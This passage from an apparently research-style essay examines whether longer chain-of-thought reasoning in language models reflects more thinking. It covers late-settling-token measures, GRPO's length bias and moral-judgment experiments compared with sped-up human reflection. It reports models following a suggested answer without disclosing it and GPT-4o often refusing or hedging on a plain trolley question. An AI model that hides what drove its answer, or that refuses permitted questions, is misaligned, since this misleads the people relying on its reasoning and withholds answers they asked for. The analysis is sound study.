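| total | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| is | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 408 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 7 |
| . | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only "408" qualifies, so the ratio is 1/5, or 0.2. In the row for "total", the prediction comes close to the final one at layer 2, moves away, and returns only at layer 7. The formula uses only the first layer where the prediction comes close, so it counts "total" as settled early despite the later change. If the definition required the prediction to stay close, "total" would also qualify and the ratio would be 0.4.

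In real models, the measure picks out plausible tokens. Words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while results after an equals sign settle late. Across the 32 combinations of model and test, the ratio's average correlation with accuracy was 0.69, compared with −0.59 for length. The best measure of the model's confidence in its own output came fairly close, at 0.61.

Each of these correlations is also calculated from just five groups of answers. Averaging within groups removes most of the noise, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the ratio predicts whether a particular answer is right. With five independent points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and 12 of the 32 do. Two of the 32 are negative, including −0.66 for Qwen3-30B on the 2024 AIME. The correlations also depend on the distance measure. When Chen and colleagues replaced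 the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the correlation for one model on the 2025 AIME went from strongly positive to −0.70.

If the groups mix questions, the ratio could also reflect how easy the question is. Choosing among answers to the same question is a fairer test. Chen and colleagues selected the 24 of 48 answers with the highest ratio in their first 50 tokens and took a vote among them. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7% this way, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48. The gain is less than one question out of 30, but the method used half as much compute and was clearly more accurate than choosing by length.

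The ratio is harder to accept as a measure of effort. Every token passes through every layer, whether its prediction settles at layer 2 or layer 35, so late settling doesn't mean that the network performed more operations. The ratio also measures the share of tokens that settle late, not their total number. In one pair of answers to a geometry question, the right one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while the wrong one, which ended in a guess, had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The right answer therefore had about 700 late-settling tokens and the wrong one about 3,850, so if late settling is effort, the wrong answer took over five times as much despite its lower ratio.

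Results from GPT-OSS-120B support the same conclusion, since its accuracy rose and its ratio fell at higher effort settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spread its computation over more tokens and did less at each one, and they caution against comparing the ratio between models or settings.

### How training can lengthen text without need

DeepSeek's developers interpreted the growing length of R1-Zero's responses as growing thinking time. Kambhampati and colleagues reject this interpretation and cite later work that questions it. One reason for doubt is that the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can reward longer responses regardless of whether a problem needs them.

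For each of the $G$ answers in a group, GRPO turns the reward $R_i$ (say, 1 if right and 0 if wrong) into a score relative to the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the same $A_i$. Without the terms that keep training stable, the original version of the objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|} r_{i,t}\,A_i$$

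where $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $r_{i,t}$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The length term is $1/|\tau_i|$. It looks harmless, since it only turns a sum over the answer's tokens into an average, but it makes the push on each token weaker in a longer answer.

If a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so $A_i$ is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

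| Answer | Tokens | $A_i$ | Push on each token, $A_i/\lvert\tau_i\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 500 | +1 | +0.00200 |
| Right, long | 2,000 | +1 | +0.00050 |
| Wrong, short | 1,000 | −1 | −0.00100 |
| Wrong, long | 4,000 | −1 | −0.00025 |

If the two wrong answers are identical until one stops and the other writes "wait" and continues, training pushes down the probability of stopping four times as hard as the probability of "wait". Over many such groups, the model learns to keep writing when it is getting a question wrong. For right answers, the bias favours stopping. If a model mostly fails, its responses can therefore grow longer even if the extra text never corrects an answer. The same bias would make wrong answers longer than right ones, as researchers find when they compare repeated answers.

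The version of GRPO that Ding and colleagues describe divides by the combined length of all the answers in the group. In the example, every token gets a push of 1/7,500 up or down, so stopping and writing "wait" are penalized equally. This removes the bias, but words such as "wait" can also make their own repetition more likely. When Ding and colleagues inserted one "wait" into answers that had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens.

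None of this shows how much of R1-Zero's growth in output was unnecessary. Its accuracy rose a lot over the same period, and some of the added text probably helped. But developers can often shorten a model's output considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. Du and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it with a token penalty that depends on a problem's difficulty. Its average output on their maths questions fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, while its accuracy went from 14.5% to 15.5%.

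### What a token count is good for

Token counts are a good measure of cost. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models on its tests. Comparing costs between models also requires their token prices. On OckBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4, but its output cost about half as much ($4.70 against $9.50).

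A token count can also roughly indicate which questions are harder for a given model, if the setting stays the same and the questions are of a familiar kind. Averaging the counts from several answers is better, since one answer can be long by chance. For GPT-OSS-20B, Arthur found that averaging 25 runs at a higher temperature raised the correlation with human times from 0.41 to 0.55, and that the correlation became stable after 19 runs.

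Token counts don't show which of two models thought harder, because one may be wordier or may do more work before it writes anything, as GPT-6 Astra can. The longer of two answers to the same question is not necessarily better considered, either. If a model that usually writes 5,000 tokens writes 30,000, most likely the question is hard for it or it has got stuck, and either is a reason to check the answer more carefully.

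## Whether longer test-time reasoning resembles sped-up human reflection

Extra tokens are poor evidence that a model has considered its answer better. Proposals that rely on sped-up reflection need the extra reasoning to reach the conclusions a person would have reached by thinking longer. Longer reasoning by a model comes closest to this on problems with checkable answers. On moral and contested questions, switching reasoning on changes few verdicts, and researchers have barely tested the effect of making the reasoning longer.

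### What a speedup keeps the same

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, "thought faster", were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". To illustrate faster thinking, he imagined someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a simple method using only three ropes and a teddy bear.

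Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to include thinking smarter, as long as that only means giving existing mental processes more computing power or more neurons. The further this goes, the less the person may recognise the result, a gap he calls distance. The distance is short if the person would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. He would be much more willing to block an action because of a distant conclusion than to start one.

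In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes a purer case of sped-up thinking, which he calls speed superintelligence. According to Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum, such a system has the abilities of a typical human mind but works much faster. One of Bostrom's examples is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a brain, that runs a million times faster than the original. It could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

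If $s_0$ is a person's state of mind at the start and $f$ is one step of their thinking, then after $N$ steps they reach

$$s_N = f^N(s_0)$$

Speeding up a person's reflection fits more steps into the same time without changing their starting state $s_0$ or the function $f$ that updates it at each step. Anything the person learns along the way becomes part of their state.

Running a language model on faster chips is the literal equivalent of speeding up human thought, and it only produces the same text sooner. A larger token budget can change the process that produces the text. A higher effort setting may make the model write differently from the first token, and training a model to reason at length changes its weights. Among the ways to give a model more tokens, the closest to a speedup is letting it continue after it reaches its token limit.

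The settings that limit reasoning length are also unreliable. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asked models to use at most 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens, through a service that passes requests to many providers. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 tokens whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to the limits but averaged only 620 tokens at the highest one. Anyone who compares "short" and "long" reasoning without counting the tokens may be comparing nearly equal amounts.

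Sped-up human reflection would also extend a particular person's thinking, while a model that writes for longer extends its own. Its conclusions could stand in for a person's only if it started from that person's values and reasoned as they would. Yudkowsky warns that calling a process an extrapolation of someone's wishes doesn't make it one. For example, we could replace a man called Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call the result what Fred wants.

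### Four conditions for the analogy

A longer chain of thought would resemble a longer human reflection if it met four conditions:

- The added steps do work, so they can change the answer or improve the case for it.
- They build on earlier steps instead of repeating or ignoring them.
- The conclusion answers to reasons that the reasoner finds on the way, so different reasons would have led to a different conclusion.
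- The reasoner's standards persist, or change only for reasons the reasoner would accept.

Added steps clearly do work when a problem needs more serial depth than one forward pass provides, but past some point they can do harm. In an experiment in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), models had to reason for a set budget of between 500 and 16,000 tokens. The experimenters added "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop early and cut it off at the limit. They measured the marginal utility of another 500 tokens:

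$$MU(t) = \text{Acc}(t+500) - \text{Acc}(t)$$

When the token budget rose beyond about 7,000, the model's accuracy fell, because the extra text turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. This happened at smaller budgets on easier problems. People can also talk themselves out of a right answer, so the result doesn't refute the analogy with human reflection. But inserting "Wait" to prolong the reasoning nudges the model towards doubt, and a person given more time would not get that nudge.

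In written arithmetic, each result depends on specific earlier lines. In harder problems, re-examining an assumption can change the direction of all the reasoning that follows. But most single steps have no measurable effect, and in performative reasoning a model goes back over its options while its confidence stays the same.

Models often don't base their conclusions on reasons. A model that adopts a professor's suggestion and then derives it has not reached that conclusion by following an argument, even if the derivation influences the final answer. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence from models that sometimes act against their own moral judgment. Before acting, the model was asked either to think about what was at stake or to do a non-moral task of the same length. Moral reasoning cut the probability of a choice that violated the model's judgment to about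 31% of its level after the non-moral task in Llama 3.1, and to about 73% in OLMo 3. Since the tasks were equally long, the content of the reasoning mattered. In one comparison, though, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect. The experiment also shows models acting on judgments they already had, rather than reaching better ones.

A model's weights stay fixed while it reasons, so one might expect its standards to persist better than a person's. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) put models through dilemmas that escalated over five steps. Every model's preferences kept the same direction but shifted in strength, and most models ranked care highest and loyalty lowest. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts in 54 experiments. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of each model's runs from the first version onward,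 and persisted even after more than 100 modifications. But a model can keep stating a value while its behaviour changes. Standards that no argument could change would also be a bad sign, because reflection sometimes gives people good reasons to revise theirs.

### How well people know their own reasons

People often fail to report what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the rightmost one almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position might have affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

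In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Learning "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across several such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Students explained their choice by saying that they liked the box or that their mother used the brand. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in such experiments apply common beliefs about why anyone would act that way, instead of observing their own thinking. Outsiders who only heard about the situation tended to give the same explanations.

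People will also defend a choice they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including suspicions they reported later. One participant gave earrings as a reason, although only the rejected woman wore any.

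The same trick works on moral views. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a paper survey that secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated. When participants read their answers back, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of the view they had just given.

*Why Do Humans Reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) argues that reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging their arguments. This would explain why people are so good at producing reasons and so bad at finding fault with them. The theory, called the argumentative theory, predicts that someone thinking alone will mostly collect support for what they already believe, while people who disagree will correct one another. The paper's evidence includes an experiment by Moshman and Geil using a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards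 to turn over to test a rule. The puzzle was solved by 9% of individuals and 75% of groups of five or six.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) later tested the theory using choice blindness in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They had people write arguments for their answers to logic problems, then presented one of these arguments as someone else's. More than half of the people who did not notice that it was their own argument rejected it, and they rejected it more often when the answer was invalid.

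### What human rationalisation does for the analogy

These experiments answer the objection that a model cannot have deliberated if its explanation is false. By that standard, people would rarely deliberate either. A shopper who denies the effect of position resembles a model that follows a hint without mentioning it, so it seems unfair to require better self-knowledge of the model. The argumentative theory also fits the finding by Arcuschin and colleagues that strong models recognised their own illogical steps when shown them in a separate conversation.

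The resemblance is limited because the shoppers explained their choices afterwards, so their explanations could not have affected those choices. A chain of thought comes before the answer and feeds into it, which makes it closer to a person's working notes. A better match for the shoppers' explanations would be what a model writes when a user asks it to justify an earlier answer. Most of these human experiments also involved quick choices, so they provide little evidence about what a week of thought does.

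The reply weakens human reflection as a benchmark but doesn't show that we should trust the conclusions of longer reasoning. If people who think alone mostly gather arguments for their existing views, a thousand extra years of thinking might just make them more certain. Finding the same fault in a model would give us a reason to doubt its conclusions as well as theirs.

Yudkowsky partly anticipates this problem. In one of his examples, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but the real cause is that Fred hates him. Yudkowsky would have the AI look inside Fred's mind, find the hatred, and work out what Fred would want with less of it, rather than start from his stated reason. That takes access to causes that Fred can't or won't report, which a longer list of his stated reasons would not provide. Yudkowsky also refuses to extrapolate the person someone would become by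 deciding everything alone "in a padded cell". A model that writes 30,000 tokens to itself is still reasoning alone, and if Mercier and Sperber are right about solitary reasoning, Yudkowsky's restriction matters more than speed.

### Moral verdicts with reasoning off and on

The most direct comparison of moral answers is in Madur's (2026) *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, which tested five models on 100 scenarios with reasoning off (or at its minimum) and on. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboos and current disputes such as autonomous weapons. For each one, the models gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical framework they were applying, such as utilitarianism. Each model answered three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority answers.

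| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed | Framework labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

All five models changed their framework more often than their verdict. We would expect this if they reached a verdict first and then chose a framework to fit it, but it doesn't prove that they did, because different frameworks often support the same verdict. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since even within one mode the framework varied between the three attempts on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, and the verdict varied on up to 7.

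Reasoning hardly affected how much the models agreed overall. On Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Agreement improved on ten of these scenarios, worsened on four and stayed the same on seven. Madur notes that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. He also picked those scenarios because the models had disagreed in one set of noisy answers, so a second set without reasoning might have shown somewhat more agreement too. On four of the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed without reasoning, one model disagreed with the others after reasoning.

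Some models also treated like cases more consistently when they reasoned, which looks more like what reflection should do. Madur included ten cases in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race, religion or occupation. DeepSeek's verdict depended on these details in three of the ten cases without reasoning and in one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two cases to one, and no model got worse. Most people would accept on reflection that like cases should be treated alike, but a change of one or two cases is very little evidence.

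In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found that reasoning can change a model's moral assessment without changing its decision. In their scenarios, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. In an earlier study with the same scenarios, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Most models chose at random. In five of the seven model families that could run with or without reasoning, turning it on made the models hold the patient with that history more responsible for the illness and its consequences. Ratings in two families moved by more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The models still overwhelmingly chose at random.

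Across all configurations, reasoning models gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful history 9.4% of the time, and non-reasoning models did so 24.7% of the time. That gap overstates the effect of reasoning, because one non-reasoning model, Llama 4 Scout, chose that patient almost every time. Hosseini and colleagues describe the preference for choosing at random as a stable commitment to fairness. In most of the reasoning texts they examined where a model held the patient with the harmful history highly responsible but still chose at random, it acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. These texts read as if the model was weighing the two considerations, but a model would also write this way if training had already settled the decision, and comparing the reasoning and non-reasoning modes can't show which happened.

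The models took morally relevant facts into account even when they wrote no reasoning before answering. When one patient had known the health risks, non-reasoning models gave the kidney to the other 37.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% when the first patient had no way of knowing. People's answers hardly varied with this detail.

### Whether reasoning makes models utilitarian

Some psychologists hold that people who deliberate give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, meaning they more readily sacrifice one person to save several. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was much more utilitarian than GPT-4o, and asked whether better reasoning was making models more utilitarian. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their experiment with four OpenAI models and several wordings.

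In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. GPT-4o endorsed pulling it only 14% of the time when the prompt was "Should I pull the lever?" with no description of the case, mainly because it often refused or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the case, or was about whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% or 100% of the time, like the reasoning models. The low rate on the first prompt was therefore mostly due to caution about giving advice rather than a different moral view.

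In the footbridge version, stopping the trolley requires pushing a person off a bridge. With a full description, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 endorsed pushing 71% and 43% of the time, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. When the question was whether pushing was morally permissible, o3 endorsed it only 9% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 92%. Himmelreich compared different models, so training could explain their differences. The large wording effects are still a problem for the analogy with human reflection. People's moral answers also depend on wording, but reflection should reduce that dependence, and o3's answers to the footbridge case varied more with the wording than GPT-4o's did.

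### Whether more reasoning hardens a view

None of these moral experiments compares short reasoning with long reasoning in one model. The best evidence on length comes from neighbouring kinds of judgment. Kraishan tested whether more reasoning reduces biases that psychologists associate with quick thinking, using 30 management decisions and seven models. Each decision came in a neutral version and one with an irrelevant feature, such as a number that might pull an estimate towards it (anchoring). The bias score is

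$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average options the model chose with and without the feature, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the usual human direction.

Anchoring averaged 0.163, which would be a shift of about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. No model's biases reliably shrank as it wrote more. An instruction to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by 0.015 on average, which could be chance with so few questions. Kraishan argues that the comparison with slow, careful human thinking fails its main test. That holds for the lengths he tested, which reached about 3,400 tokens in one model but stayed below about 800 in the two whose reasoning he could switch off. It doesn't rule out an effect of much longer reasoning.

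On questions where people disagree, a model's training may matter more than how long it reasons. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict what share of people would call a post hateful, see a given emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply to another, and measured how far each prediction was from the actual share. On items where people were closely split, models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers beat comparable chat models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Chat models did better in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned before answering. Making the reinforcement-trained models reason longer by adding "Wait" once or twice rarely helped.

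Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to look for one in every problem. They read 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model mostly assumed that everyone would apply the written guidelines the same way, while the chat model considered people with different backgrounds.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Findings of ACL 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues separated the effect of the reasoning text from the effect of the model reading it. They used questions about what a sentence implies, each with judgments from 100 people. In one set, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Seven reasoning models wrote chains of thought, and each model then answered after reading its own text and each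 of the others'.

The text largely determined a model's top answer, but the probabilities given to the alternatives depended mostly on which of the seven models had read it. On one set of questions, the text accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how often the top answer was right. But which model read the text accounted for 83.3% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the spread of human opinion, and the text itself for only 8.7%.

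The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it looks, because reasoning texts often end by stating the answer and the models could copy it. When Chen and colleagues cut each text into ten parts and had the models answer after each one, the text accounted for 4.3% of the variation in accuracy at the halfway point, 65.2% after nine parts, and nearly all of it after the tenth. Part of that final jump probably comes from copying. The questions also concern what sentences mean, not what is right. Still, the experiment gives a specific sense in which reasoning can harden a view, since the text leads the model to one answer but has little effect on how it weighs the others. Reading a text did usually bring the model's probabilities somewhat closer to the spread of human answers.

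Repeated moral reflection can also converge for reasons that have little to do with argument. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) told models over many rounds to improve their responses, and performance levelled off. They trace this to the repeated instruction, which keeps activating the same moral concepts and reduces the model's uncertainty. A person given the same reminder before every sentence might converge too. Yudkowsky asks for wishes that would converge as people learned and grew, so convergence under a repeated prompt is weak evidence of the kind he meant.

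Models' moral verdicts shift a little when reasoning is on, and there is weak evidence that different models' verdicts converge. The evidence that reasoning hardens models' answers is somewhat better, but it comes mainly from questions about other people's opinions or the meaning of sentences. These results are not enough to predict what a model would conclude about a moral question after a million tokens.

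### Why progress in mathematics is not enough

Longer reasoning has greatly improved models' mathematics, but it may not do the same for their ethics, partly because of how models are trained. When a program can check the final answer, reinforcement learning strengthens habits that lead to right answers, such as testing a result or abandoning a failed approach. No program can check which of two patients should get a kidney. Developers can reward the answers that human raters or another model prefer, but that trains models to produce whatever those judges find convincing.

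Mistakes are also harder to detect in moral reasoning than in arithmetic. Someone who calculates that 17 × 24 is 418 can discover the mistake by dividing 418 by 17, which leaves a remainder of 10. A moral argument can include a plausible but mistaken step and continue for pages without reaching a contradiction.

Spending more computation on a question can strengthen an unexamined view. If a model answers a maths problem correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority vote among 25 attempts will be right about 85% of the time. If the model instead picks one side of a moral question 60% of the time, the same vote will favour that side about 85% of the time, whether or not the preference is justified.

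In *MoReBench* (2025), models' scores on maths, coding and science tests did not predict how well their moral reasoning met experts' criteria. For the study, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria for good reasoning across 1,000 scenarios, such as identifying who an action would harm.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that the benchmark underrates the models. They asked models to write criteria for each case, as the experts had done. Three leading models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' criteria, while their ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. The result is good evidence that models can identify most of the relevant considerations, although a long list has more chances to match than an essay does.

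This result is weaker evidence that longer reasoning improves moral judgment, because four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covered 81% to 86% of the considerations, almost as much as the leading models. If a small model can already list the considerations, the remaining task is to weigh them, and Zhu and Lazar treat listing considerations and organising them into a reasonable answer as different abilities.

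Some of the gains should carry over to moral questions, because these have factual and logical parts. A model that reasons well can work out the consequences of a policy or notice that two principles conflict. Yudkowsky's banana example is this kind of problem, since the person's goal stays the same and they can recognise the simpler method. It is much harder to judge whether more thinking has helped when the question is which goals to have.
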